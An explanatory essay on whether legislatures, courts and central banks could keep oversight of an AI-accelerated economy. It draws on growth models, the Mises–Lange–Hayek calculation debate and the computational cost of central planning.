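# Could human institutions keep oversight of an economy run at machine speed?

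## Oversight, decision cycles and how fast an economy could grow

Economic oversight is the power to know what an economy is doing, to change its direction, and to replace whoever or whatever runs it. In most countries several institutions share this power. Statistical offices measure output and prices, central banks set interest rates, legislatures write budgets and laws, courts decide what the laws mean, and voters can dismiss the government. All of them work at the speed of meetings, hearings and elections. If artificial intelligence (AI) came to run most production and trade, the economy might change much faster than that. People might still be able to steer it, or oversight might have to pass to machines as well.

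Oversight differs from management, which means making each decision, and from planning, which means allocating resources among uses. Mises, Lange and Hayek were debating planning when they argued over whether anyone could run an economy rationally without markets. Overseers can do much less. Shareholders, for example, can sack a chief executive whose daily decisions they never see. A central bank oversees lending by moving one interest rate, without approving any mortgages.

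Korinek (2026), in *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making*, sorts the economic uses of AI by how much they leave to people. With a spreadsheet, the human decides and the machine computes. With a credit score, the machine recommends and a human approves. In algorithmic trading, people set the objective and the machine decides. More autonomous systems interpret or set the objectives themselves. People stop managing once the machine decides, but those who set the objective can still oversee it as long as they can see the results and take the authority back. Korinek thinks economies are moving quickly from approval to delegation, and that economists have barely begun to think about the consequences.

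An economy run at machine speed, meaning a pace set by computers, could have transactions too fast for people to follow, growth too fast for institutions to follow, or both. Trading firms' computers already buy and sell shares in millionths of a second in economies that grow by 2 or 3% a year. China's economy grew at close to 10% a year for three decades after 1980, doubling about every seven years, while much of its business was still done on paper. Fast growth makes the rules themselves outdated, even when people can follow each transaction. For example, a law that exempts firms below a fixed turnover exempts hardly any of them if turnovers grow sixteenfold before the legislature reviews it.

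### How long human decisions take

An institution's decision cycle is the time it needs to notice a change, decide on a response and put it into effect. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, schedules eight interest-rate meetings a year, about six and a half weeks apart. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, publishes its first estimate of a quarter's gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything the economy produces) about a month after the quarter ends, then revises it in each of the next two months. US law requires the president to propose a budget in early February for the year that begins in October.

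Laws and lawsuits can take years. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the act came into force in August 2024. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020. The judge ruled on liability in August 2024 and on remedies in September 2025, before any appeal. Elections are also years apart, since an American president serves four years and a British parliament can sit for five.

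The table gives the factor by which an economy grows while each of these processes runs its course.

| Process | Length | 3% a year | 30% a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Federal Reserve rate meeting to the next | 6½ weeks | 1.004 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| Middle of a quarter to its first GDP estimate | 2½ months | 1.006 | 1.06 | 1.16 |
| US budget proposal to the end of the budget year | 20 months | 1.05 | 1.55 | 3.2 |
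| EU AI Act, proposal to entry into force | 3.3 years | 1.10 | 2.4 | 9.8 |
| US presidential term | 4 years | 1.13 | 2.9 | 16 |
| Google search case, complaint to remedies | 4.9 years | 1.16 | 3.6 | 30 |

Central bankers and statisticians could cope tolerably well with growth of 30% a year, which doubles the economy every 2.6 years. Legislators and judges would struggle, because they would finish their work in an economy two to four times the size of the one they started in. Growth would have to be far more extreme for the faster institutions to fail too. If output doubled every month, it would nearly triple between two rate meetings, and the first GDP estimate would describe an economy less than a fifth of its size at the time of publication. Growth that fast could not last a four-year presidential term, because output would have to double 48 times.

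Institutions can also act faster than their schedules. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the Federal Reserve cut rates twice between scheduled meetings, and Congress passed a rescue package of about $2 trillion within weeks. But nearly everyone agreed on what the emergency was. The normal schedules are a better guide to how long contested decisions take, and even they leave out the time a decision needs to have its effect. A change in interest rates takes a year or more to fully affect prices.

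### Why some models give very fast growth

In an ordinary economy output needs both machines and people. Machines accumulate, because a society can set aside part of its output to build more of them, and people do not accumulate in that way. Past some point extra machines lack hands to work them, and growth then depends on making each worker more productive, which the developed world has done at about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review that they revised in September 2025, work out what happens when machines can do the workers' jobs. In the simplest case output is

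Y = AK + BL

where K is the stock of machines, L the number of workers, B what a worker produces and A what a machine produces, counted in machines per year. Labour no longer limits anything. If people save a share s of output and a share d of the machines wears out each year, then once machines do nearly all the work the stock grows at a rate of sA − d.

Suppose an economy has 100 machines, and each produces enough in a year to build one more. If people use 40% of that output to build new machines and ten old ones wear out, the stock grows by 30%, to 130. For the stock to double every year at the same rates of saving and wear, each machine would have to produce enough to build 2.75 machines a year.

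*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models the US economy with capital worth two and a half years of output, an investment rate of 20% and depreciation of 5%. With these figures, the formula gives growth of 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year. Replacing workers is therefore not enough by itself to produce very high growth rates. They also require machines that earn back their cost much sooner than today's capital does, or people who save far more. If A also keeps rising, growth speeds up, as when the number of machines doubles in one year and triples in the next.

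The idea dates back at least to 2001, when Robin Hanson modelled machines that could do all work. Since then, more attention has gone to a further feedback loop, in which AI does the research that improves AI. Research normally has diminishing returns, because each advance takes more effort than the last. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) measures whether AI research can overcome this by the number of times the effective supply of automated researchers doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if that number is above one, because the added researchers more than offset the rising difficulty, and slows if it is below one.

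*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates of this kind between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If returns stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI research would advance ten times faster than it does now within about a year and a half. This projection is for AI research, not GDP growth.

Linking automated AI research to economic growth takes a model with several sectors. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which discoveries in each research field help the others and higher output funds more research. In its simulation, full automation of software research plus 5% automation elsewhere produces a singularity within six years, meaning that output goes to infinity at a finite date. No real economy can do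 that, so the sensible reading is that growth would become very fast until something outside the model limited it. Trammell and Korinek are more guarded about this route. They find that automating production raises growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, while automating research alone may or may not.

### What holds growth back

Jones and Tonetti built their model around tasks that stay slow. They call these weak links, and the point is that a chain of essential tasks produces no more than its scarcest one allows. Let s be the share of GDP that goes to some group of tasks, and let σ measure how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, with σ below 1 when every task is essential. If machines did the whole group with infinite productivity and nothing else changed, GDP would rise by a factor of

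(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of US GDP, so if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, infinitely productive software would add about 2% to output. If AI did cognitive work worth a third of GDP with infinite productivity, output would rise by 18% at σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, and by 50% at σ = 0.5. Even infinite productivity on 95% of tasks would multiply output only about 3.6 times at σ = 0.3, which is less than two doublings. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%.

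Automation helps produce new ideas, and those ideas lead to more automation, so the effect on growth can build over time. Jones and Tonetti project this feedback loop under two assumptions about how fast machines improve. If machines keep improving at the rate seen across US private business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless people always perform some essential task. This faster scenario starts at 4.2% a year, well above actual US growth, and Jones and Tonetti present it as an extreme.

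The slower run also has a weakness. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they call heroic. In the baseline, machines in private business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If ChatGPT's automation rates are halved, that lower bound drops to 0.1 points. Different numbers would change the dates but not the logic of weak links.

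Natural resources limit growth less than one might expect. Trammell and Korinek put their share of the economy below 5%. If land is in fixed supply and has a 5% share, output no longer explodes, but growth settles at twenty times the rate of technical progress, so 1% progress gives 20% growth and output doubles in under four years. Energy use is less than one five-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the earth's surface, which leaves room for a little over twelve doublings if energy use keeps step with output. An economy that doubled yearly would reach that limit in twelve or thirteen years, and one that doubled monthly would reach it in about one year.

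Construction is a more immediate limit, because somebody has to build the chip plants, power stations and data centres. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) presents Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's projection that the AI buildout will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That averages 3.63% of US GDP a year, a larger share than the railways, the highways or the telecoms boom took.

Scarce inputs can also slow research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, data and several kinds of computing power. AI companies use much of their computing power for experiments, and if better ideas help little without more experiments to test them, a million automated researchers would mostly wait for machine time. Some methods could partly avoid this, for example improving the same model repeatedly after its initial training. People who check machines' work may be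 another scarce input, as *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues.

Slow economic growth offers little reassurance about fast transactions. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that weak links delay the gains from AI but may bring the dangers forward, because breaking one link is enough to break a chain. An AI that is superhuman only at software could add little to GDP and still let a criminal hack the financial system. Overseers could therefore face machine-speed attacks long before AI has a visible effect on growth figures.

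### What economists expect, and where growth stands

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several widely different published growth estimates. The lowest, Daron Acemoglu's, comes to about 0.12% of extra growth a year over ten years. The highest is from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who writes of 30% a year and "quite possibly multiple doublings a year".

Surveyed economists' forecasts are much nearer the bottom of the range. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (people who work at AI companies or on AI policy), 38 forecasters with proven records, and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median economist expected US growth of 2.5% a year, both around 2030 and around 2050. Economists gave an average 14% chance that AI would surpass people at most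 cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. If it did, the median economist expected 3.5% growth by mid-century and the median AI expert 5.3%. The economists' extra percentage point would make the US economy $54.7 trillion in 2050 instead of $43.7 trillion, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the paper.

These forecasts imply fairly slow doubling times. At 3.5% annual growth an economy doubles in 20 years, and at 5.3% in a little over 13. The AI experts also gave a growth rate they saw only a 10% chance of exceeding. The median was 9.3%, which would double an economy in just under eight years, about the pace Chinese institutions have experienced. Some individual experts gave figures well above 10%, which the medians don't show. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to an economy than about how fast AI would improve.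 Rapid progress in AI does not resolve that disagreement, and had not done so by late 2026.

US growth is still ordinary, with GDP rising by an average of 2.4% a year over the five years to 2025. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that data-centre building has added about 0.3% of GDP, or about 0.6% including the effect of the rise in share prices that came with it. The effect is small because American firms import most of the equipment, and imports do not count towards US output. The estimate covers only spending and leaves out any effect of AI on productivity, where Furman sees signs of a gain that are "debatable and not large".

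Others who have looked for productivity gains report much the same. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI's effects on productivity have been small so far and think the recent pickup probably has older causes. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the think tank CSIS, cites a San Francisco Fed productivity measure that strips out the effect of working people and equipment harder. That measure rose by 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026.

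### Whether institutions set the pace anyway

The economy may be unable to change faster than its institutions, because many changes depend on them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that human and organisational change, more than AI's abilities, will set the pace at which society changes. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and because untested drugs are dangerous. Two of them had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025). They reject the view, common among heads of AI companies, that superintelligence will remove such obstacles.

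Growth figures so far support their view. But the organisations that slow the use of AI are mostly firms, hospitals and professions, while those that oversee the economy are legislatures, courts and central banks, and the speeds of the two groups are not linked. Even if companies reorganised slowly enough to hold growth to 10% a year, the economy would grow to 1.6 times its starting size during a lawsuit as long as the Google case.

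The objection also assumes that existing organisations have to change before the economy does. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) quotes the opposite view, that society may be slow to let AI into medicine or law, but automated researchers would solve the remaining technical problems regardless. One can extend this argument to companies. A firm that starts out with AI agents (systems that act on their own over many steps with delegated authority) instead of staff has no departments to reorganise and nobody to retrain. If it undersells its older rivals, they can close rather than adapt, and the economy still changes.

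It is hard to say how far that would go. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between what AI can do when success is easy to verify and what it can do on open-ended work, and running a company is extremely open-ended. An AI-run firm also needs a connection to the power grid, permits, customers who trust it and courts that enforce its contracts. It could move fastest in software, online trade and finance, and much less freely in medicines or buildings, where it needs approval from someone outside the firm.

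Those outside approvals slow growth, and they are also some of the tools people use to oversee an economy. Kapoor and colleagues ask how drug testing could become faster, and they want institutions to reform. Each such reform weakens the limit on growth that their argument relies on, and the more AI could produce after an approval, the more a government stands to gain by speeding that approval up.

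## The debate over central planning and its argument about speed

For much of the twentieth century, economists argued about whether one authority could run a whole economy and keep up as it changed. This "calculation debate" concerned central planning, in which the authority sets outputs or prices for everything. Several of the arguments depend on the length of the authority's decision cycle, so they are also relevant to central banks and legislatures.

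### Mises on choosing between methods without prices

Ludwig von Mises, an Austrian economist, started the debate with an essay in 1920, while the Bolsheviks were trying to run Russia without markets. Friedrich Hayek, a younger Austrian who later joined the debate on Mises's side, published the essay in English in *Collectivist Economic Planning* (1935). Mises accepted that a socialist government could decide what it wanted people to have, since preferring 1,000 hectolitres of wine to 800 takes no calculation. He doubted that it could decide how to use capital goods, meaning the machines, materials and half-finished products that firms use to make other things. There are usually several ways to make something, and the government has to work out which wastes least.

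Mises's example was a railway. Suppose that a tunnel through a hill needs 600 tons more steel than a track around it, and saves 30,000 hours of work. (These numbers are not his.) The tunnel is worth building only if a ton of steel is worth less than 50 hours of work. That depends on what everybody else could do with the steel, which no engineer can find out by studying the hill. Where steel is for sale, shipyards and toolmakers bid against the railway for it, and the railway's managers can look up the price. If the state owns all the steel and every enterprise that uses it, nobody buys or sells steel, so it has no price. The government could still order a tunnel, but Mises thought it would be relying on vague estimates.

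Some socialists wanted to count hours of labour instead. Mises replied with an example of two goods, P and Q, that each take ten hours of labour to make. P takes eight hours of direct work plus two units of a raw material that takes an hour a unit to produce. Q takes nine hours of direct work plus one unit. Counting hours treats the two goods as equal, even though P uses twice as much of the material, which matters if the natural supply is limited. He also saw no way to compare an hour of skilled work with an hour of unskilled work except by what buyers pay for the results.

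State-owned factories already existed in 1920 and kept proper accounts, but Mises thought they managed this only because they took their prices from the private firms around them. He denied that state industries could get real prices by trading with each other. The coal and iron industries, he said, can arrive at a real price only if each owns what it sells, and then the workers have become capitalists. He gave little argument for this claim, and his opponents attacked it.

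He made one exception, for an economy where nothing ever changed. Planners there could copy the arrangements that the last market left behind and repeat them for ever. He kept this exception in *The Fundamental Problems of a Socialist Economy Under Conditions of Change*, a chapter of his book *Socialism*. He thought it had no practical use, because no real economy stands still and abolishing private property would itself change people's incomes and therefore what they bought.

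### Barone and Lange on finding prices without a market

The Italian economist Enrico Barone had already worked out in 1908 what a socialist ministry of production would have to do to make its people as well off as possible. He concluded, in an essay that Hayek included in the same volume as Mises's, that the ministry would have to bring back prices, wages, interest and profit, though perhaps under other names. It would also have to make everything at the lowest possible cost and sell it at that cost. The equations for these conditions are the same as those for a perfectly competitive market, so in principle capital goods have correct prices even if nobody trades them.

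Barone did not believe that a ministry could find those prices on paper. He thought the calculation would be huge but possible if each product had a single fixed recipe. But firms choose among recipes, and only full-scale experiments, some of which fail, can show which is cheapest. In his view, socialists who hoped to avoid the waste of bankrupt firms had not understood what production involves.

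In *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*, the Polish economist Oskar Lange (1936) proposed a way to find the prices without solving any equations. In his scheme, people choose their jobs and how to spend their wages. The state owns the large industries, and a central planning board publishes a price for each capital good. Managers must take those prices as given, use the cheapest method available, and expand output until one more unit would cost as much to make as it sells for. If a good runs short, the board raises its price, and if stocks pile up, the board lowers it. The first prices can be arbitrary, because these corrections gradually lead to the right ones. Economists call this trial-and-error pricing *tâtonnement*, French for groping, an idea Léon Walras had used in the nineteenth century to describe how markets find their prices.

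A board like this needs to know very little. It can set the price of steel without knowing how anyone makes it, as long as it knows whether steel is in short supply. Lange credited Mises with making socialists face the problem and proposed a statue of him in the hall of the future planning board, according to the introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's original essay, *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*.

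### Hayek's objection that the board is always late

Hayek thought the scheme not unreasonable for a world where conditions never changed. In a 1940 review of Lange and of a similar book by H. D. Dickinson, later included in *Individualism and Economic Order*, he compared it to solving a huge set of equations by trying out numbers while the equations keep changing. He argued that the practical test is which method adjusts faster and more completely to daily changes, and he found it hard to believe that anyone would expect the board to do better.

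His reasons were administrative. In a market, the parties to a deal can change the price as soon as they learn that conditions have changed. The board has to wait for managers to report the change, check their reports and resolve any contradictions, and then notify every manager who might use the good or a substitute. In practice, it would have to publish complete price lists, which it could do only at fairly long intervals. Hayek also noticed that Lange had never specified how long a price would last. Lange implied in one passage that the board would revise prices at the end of each accounting period, and in another that it would do so constantly.

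For a single good, it is easy to work out how wrong a late board would be. Suppose that excess demand, meaning demand minus supply, is

A − 3p

where p is the price and A stands for everything else that affects the market. Demand equals supply when p is A/3, so that is the right price. Each period the board changes the price by k times the excess demand, so k measures how strongly it reacts. Each correction then multiplies the gap between the right price and the board's price by 1 − 3k.

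Suppose A is 300, so that the right price is 100, and the board starts at 80 with k = 0.2. Excess demand is 60, so the board adds 12 and reaches 92. Excess demand falls to 24, the board adds 4.8, and the next two prices are 96.8 and 98.7. With a larger k the board can overshoot, and trial and error converges only when k is below 2/3. At k = 2/3 the price jumps between 80 and 120 forever, and at any higher k each jump is bigger than the last.

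Now let the right price rise by d every period. The gap no longer closes. It settles at the size where each correction only just keeps up with the increase:

gap = d / (3k)

| Reaction, k | Next three gaps, starting from 20, if the right price stays at 100 | Lasting gap if it rises by 1 a period | Lasting gap if it rises by 10 a period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14, 9.8, 6.9 | 3.3 | 33 |
| 0.2 | 8, 3.2, 1.3 | 1.7 | 17 |
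| 1/3 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.6 | −16, 12.8, −10.2 | 0.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.7 | −22, 24.2, −26.6 | never settles | never settles |

With k = 0.2, the board's price stays 1.7 too low if the right price rises by 1 a period and 17 too low if it rises by 10. A stronger reaction narrows the gap, but the board cannot get it down to half of d without the price swinging out of control.

A planning board can set prices more accurately by meeting more often, because the right price then moves less between meetings. Its accuracy depends on how often it meets relative to how fast the economy changes. If a board meets once a quarter and the economy starts to change ten times faster, the board has to meet about every nine days to keep its error the same.

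Forecasting also helps. The board in this example looks only at the current shortage. With d = 10 it would face the same 50-unit shortage every period, and it could close the gap by adding the trend to each correction. That works for steady growth but not for surprises, which mostly concerned Hayek. Managers would notice the trend too. Lange wanted them to treat prices as constant, but a manager who knows that steel will cost 10 more next quarter has good reason to buy it now, which makes the shortage worse. Hayek asked whether such managers would have to act as if they did not know the price would rise.

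A fair comparison also needs a figure for how long markets take to adjust, and Hayek gave none. He called the size of the difference a matter of practical judgement. Many private firms revise their price lists only once or twice a year, so the planning board should be compared with a market that also adjusts with a delay.

### Knowledge that never reaches the centre

Besides lateness, Hayek objected that a board could not set a separate price for every quality of every good in every place, so it would price whole classes of goods. A manager with a sudden local shortage could then not offer a supplier a higher price to fix it. Much of heavy industry makes ships, buildings and machines to order, and these one-off products have no standing price for a board to correct. Anyone with a cheaper method would have to persuade the board to lower the price before they could undercut other producers.

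Hayek (1945) put the argument in its best-known form in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He argued that no one person ever has all the relevant facts, although planners assume that they have the data. Many of these facts are what he called "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place" (local knowledge for short). For example, a dispatcher knows that a ship is about to sail half empty, and a foreman knows that a machine is idle. Statisticians lose such facts when they lump different items together.

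Hayek also argued in his 1945 essay that economic problems arise only because things change, and that society's main economic problem is to adapt quickly. In his example, a source of tin disappears or somebody finds a new use for it, so its price rises and thousands of users economise on it. Demand then rises for substitutes, and for substitutes for those substitutes. Hardly any of these people know what happened, and none of them has to wait for a central planner to find out. Even if AI could now bring much more local knowledge to a central planning board, that knowledge would be useless if it arrived after the tin users had to decide.

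### Lange's reply that the market is the slow machine

Lange promised Hayek an answer in 1940 but did not write one at the time. Kowalik (1987), in *Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic Operation of a Socialist Society*, thinks the most likely reason is that Lange was moving towards a mixed economy with real markets. In 1945 Lange agreed to prepare a second edition of his book on socialism, then told the publisher that the original was too far from his current views to revise. He changed his mind about socialism more than once, according to Econlib's *Oskar Ryszard Lange*. In Kowalik's account, Lange finally answered Hayek in *The Computer and the Market*, an essay published in 1967, two years after Lange's death.

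Lange wrote there that if he were rewriting his old work, he would tell Hayek to put the equations on a computer and have the solution in less than a second. He regarded the market as a computing device from before the electronic age. It solves the same equations, but people must trade at wrong prices until the errors shrink, and it can overshoot much as the board does when k is large. When this year's price is high, farmers plant a lot, and the resulting glut lowers next year's price. They then plant too little, and the price rises again. Lange cited these "cobweb" cycles, along with swings in stocks and investment and the business cycle, as evidence that a market may never settle. Wrong prices also make some people richer and others poorer, and the losers may resist the adjustment. A computer can try wrong prices without anybody trading at them, and its designers can make sure that it converges.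 Lange acknowledged that in the 1930s he had taken it for granted that trial and error would converge.

But a board that calculates quickly may still be slow to respond. The computer replaces only one step in Hayek's list, working out new prices, and Lange did not discuss the delays in the others. Suppose that reports take three weeks to arrive, and that checking them, calculating prices and sending out the new price list take a week each. A computer that does the calculation in a second cuts the cycle from six weeks to five, and the board's error by about a sixth.

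Electronic networks have since shortened several of those steps too. Large online retailers change millions of prices a day without printing a list, and their sales records reach head office automatically. Hayek's claim that a board could revise prices only at long intervals therefore depended partly on slow paperwork. Faster networks alone do not solve the separate problem he raised of facts that nobody reports.

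Lange wanted to keep markets alongside computers. He conceded that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer, or too expensive to compute, and he would leave those to the market. Socialist countries already sold consumer goods in shops, and he saw no sense in replacing an institution that worked. Planners could use a computer to forecast what people would buy, but actual sales would have to confirm the forecast.

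Lange took a different view of long-term investment. Today's prices reflect today's incomes, techniques and tastes, and large investments change all of these. People began to want television sets only once there was a television industry. He therefore wanted planners to choose a goal, such as the largest possible rise in national income over some period, list the constraints, and have a computer find the best plan. The same calculation yields shadow prices. The shadow price of steel, for example, is the amount one more ton would add to whatever the planners are maximizing. He argued that planners needed these future prices and that the market had never been able to supply them.

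That overstates the case, since investors in shares and long-term contracts bet on future conditions. Shadow prices are also only as good as the planners' guesses about techniques and tastes that do not exist yet. Still, Lange's complaint about current prices gets stronger as growth accelerates. If an economy doubled every year and a factory took three years to build, the prices used to justify building it would come from an economy one-eighth the size of the one it opened in.

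### Two histories of who won

Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, describe two rival histories of the debate. In the textbook version, which Abram Bergson, Paul Samuelson and Joseph Schumpeter told after the Second World War, Lange won the debate. Barone had proved that socialism and perfect competition lead to the same equations, so Mises was wrong to call rational planning impossible. Hayek then retreated to the weaker claim that nobody could solve so many equations in practice, and Lange explained how to plan without solving them.

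Don Lavoie, an American economist, rejected this account in *Rivalry and Central Planning* (1985). On his reading, Mises and Hayek had always been talking about a changing economy, and neither had retreated. Lange had answered a question they had not asked, about an economy at rest. Lavoie also thought the number of equations was irrelevant because nobody could write them down, and he criticised Hayek for mentioning it.

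The collapse of the Soviet bloc helped Lavoie's side. Robert Heilbroner, a prominent American socialist, had learned as a student in the 1930s that Lange had won the debate, but in 1990 he wrote in the *New Yorker* that Mises had been right. Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024), who tell this story in *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, largely share Lavoie's view and complain that agreement with Mises has since faded. They cite Duncan Foley, who pointed out in 2020 that electronic computers could tackle problems of the size Mises had in mind. The Soviet collapse is weaker evidence than Heilbroner suggested, at least against Lange, because Soviet planners never tried his trial-and-error pricing. They mostly set output targets and left official prices unchanged for years at a time.

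Lavoie seems right that change was in the argument from the beginning, because Mises made his exception for a static economy in 1920, long before Lange replied. But most of Mises's essay is about the lack of prices for capital goods, and Lange had an answer to that. Cottrell and Cockshott, who defend socialist planning, accept neither history. They think Lange's model was a poor guide to a real socialist economy, but they insist that computing power matters to the outcome. They have a case on speed even by Hayek's standard, because he made quick adjustment the practical test of a system, and better machines can help a planning board adjust more quickly.

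### How much of this applies to an overseer

Mises's objection does not apply to an overseer who leaves prices to buyers and sellers, because the overseer never has to work out what steel is worth. This would hold even in an economy full of AI agents, provided they traded on behalf of owners who really gained and lost. Hayek's objection about local detail is also much weaker here. A central bank can do its job without hearing about idle machines and half-empty ships, because it needs to know about inflation and employment, for which averages are enough.

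The debate gives little help with choosing goals. Mises assumed that the government would know what it wanted, and Lange's computer could not start until somebody gave it an objective.

Hayek's objection about lateness still applies when an overseer sets only one interest rate, tax threshold or borrowing limit, if the overseer corrects it at intervals and in response to what has already happened. This is because the formula for the gap doesn't depend on how many prices the board sets. But how much the error matters depends on what is being set. If a board sets the price of steel at 83 when it should be 100, factories run out of steel, whereas if a legislature makes the same mistake with the turnover at which small firms start paying a tax, some shopkeepers pay it a year or two early.

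## Whether computers can calculate a plan in time

Lange's claim that a computer could solve Hayek's equations in less than a second is true of some planning problems but not others. The easiest is balancing, or working out how much of everything an economy must make to deliver a given list of goods. Optimising is harder because planners must also choose the list and the methods of production. Finding a market equilibrium can be harder still. An equilibrium is a set of prices at which everyone buys and sells what suits them best, and no good runs short or piles up.

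### Balancing inputs and outputs

An economy has to mine more coal than its households burn, because the mines use coal themselves and so do the ironworks that supply them. Let d be the list of goods that people consume, x the list of total outputs, and A a table of recipes that gives the inputs for one unit of each good. Total output has to cover both the inputs and the consumption:

x = Ax + d

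Planners can solve this by repeated substitution. They first guess that x equals d, calculate the inputs needed to produce that much, add those inputs to d, and use the total as their next guess.

In *Against Hayek*, Cockshott and Cottrell (2007) calculate a plan for an economy with four goods, which are coal, iron, corn and bread. People want 20,000 tons of coal and 1,000 tons of bread. Making a ton of coal takes 0.2 tons of coal and 0.1 tons of iron. A ton of iron takes 2 tons of coal and 0.05 tons of iron, a ton of corn takes 0.1 tons of corn and 0.02 tons of iron, and a ton of bread takes 1.5 tons of corn and 0.5 tons of coal.

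| Tons | Iron | Coal | Corn | Bread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 0 | 20,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1st estimate | 2,000 | 24,500 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| 2nd estimate | 2,580 | 29,400 | 1,650 | 1,000 |
| 3rd estimate | 3,102 | 31,540 | 1,665 | 1,000 |
| 20th estimate | 3,708 | 34,896 | 1,667 | 1,000 |

The first estimate takes the coal and bread that people consume and adds the inputs needed to make them. The second adds the inputs needed to make those inputs, and so on. Each round reduces the error to a little under 60% of its previous size, so after about 20 rounds the figures are right to the nearest ton. The errors shrink in this way in any economy that can make more than it uses up in production.

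Computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of entries in the recipe table, which is kept down because most goods need only a tiny fraction of the others as inputs. On a 2004 personal computer, Cockshott and Cottrell balanced a million products with about 60 inputs each in 68 seconds. They estimated that ten million products with 2,000 inputs each would take a 2006 processor about an hour. In *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning*, Samothrakis (2020) balanced up to 50,000 industrial goods on a desktop processor in under 20 seconds. He also let the recipes change with the scale of production, since a factory that doubles its output rarely needs exactly twice the staff.

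So Lange was not far off about balancing. But in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), the statistician Cosma Shalizi objects that this is the easy part, and that mathematicians have known how to solve such equations since the early nineteenth century. The method assumes that planners have already decided how much of every good they want and chosen a single way to make each one. In Mises's railway example, planners could use it to add up the steel for the tunnel or for the track around the hill, but not to choose between them. Cockshott and Cottrell mention more sophisticated algorithms with similar running times, but the timings they published in 2007 are for balancing alone.

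### Finding the best plan

Suppose the mines could also get a ton of coal with half as much iron and two more days of labour. If every one of a million goods had two recipes like this, there would be 2^1,000,000 combinations to balance and compare. Linear programming, which the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed in 1939, finds the best combination without trying them all. Planners give each good a value, and the computer looks for the outputs with the highest total value that the available resources allow. The method is linear, meaning that doubling the inputs always doubles the output.

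Shalizi estimated how long this would take for a whole country in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012). The best guarantee he knew of for the number of arithmetic steps was proportional to

(m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε)

where n is the number of quantities to choose, m the number of constraints, and ε the error that planners will accept. If constraints multiply along with quantities, the work grows as n^3.5, and a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long. Accepting a rougher plan hardly helps, because an error a thousand times larger (0.1% instead of 0.0001%) only halves the work.

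Good software in 2012 could solve a problem with 12 million variables in a few minutes, which Shalizi generously reduced to one second. He chose 12 million because the economist Alec Nove had counted that many distinct products in the Soviet Union of 1983. But planners need a separate variable for each good in each place, because a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow. With a thousand places there are 12 billion variables, and because solving time grows much faster than the number of variables, one second becomes 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years.

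A plan also has to account for when goods arrive, since fuel delivered in April can't heat a house in January. Planning for each week of the year would involve 52 times as many variables and, by the same formula, take a million times longer to calculate. Planners can't simply split the country into small problems, because all industries compete for the same workers. Shalizi thinks that if planners ignored those links, each piece of the plan would behave much like a firm, and the mismatches between pieces would look much like the disorder of a market. Finding only the right prices, and letting firms choose the quantities, would require a calculation about as large.

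Fixed costs make planning difficult in a different way. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and fuel however few people are on board, but the solution to a linear program may include three-tenths of a flight. Once planners have to decide whether to run each flight or build each steel mill at all, they have no general method that is fast in every case. Fixed costs also undermine the proofs that markets are efficient, so this difficulty does not favour markets over planning.

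### How Shalizi's estimate has aged

Shalizi estimated that computers would need about 35 more doublings in speed, or half a century of progress, to make up for the factor of 30 billion. Only 14 years later, Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck (2026) solved a linear program with 13.6 billion variables in *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale*. It took 32 minutes on 76 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also run most AI.

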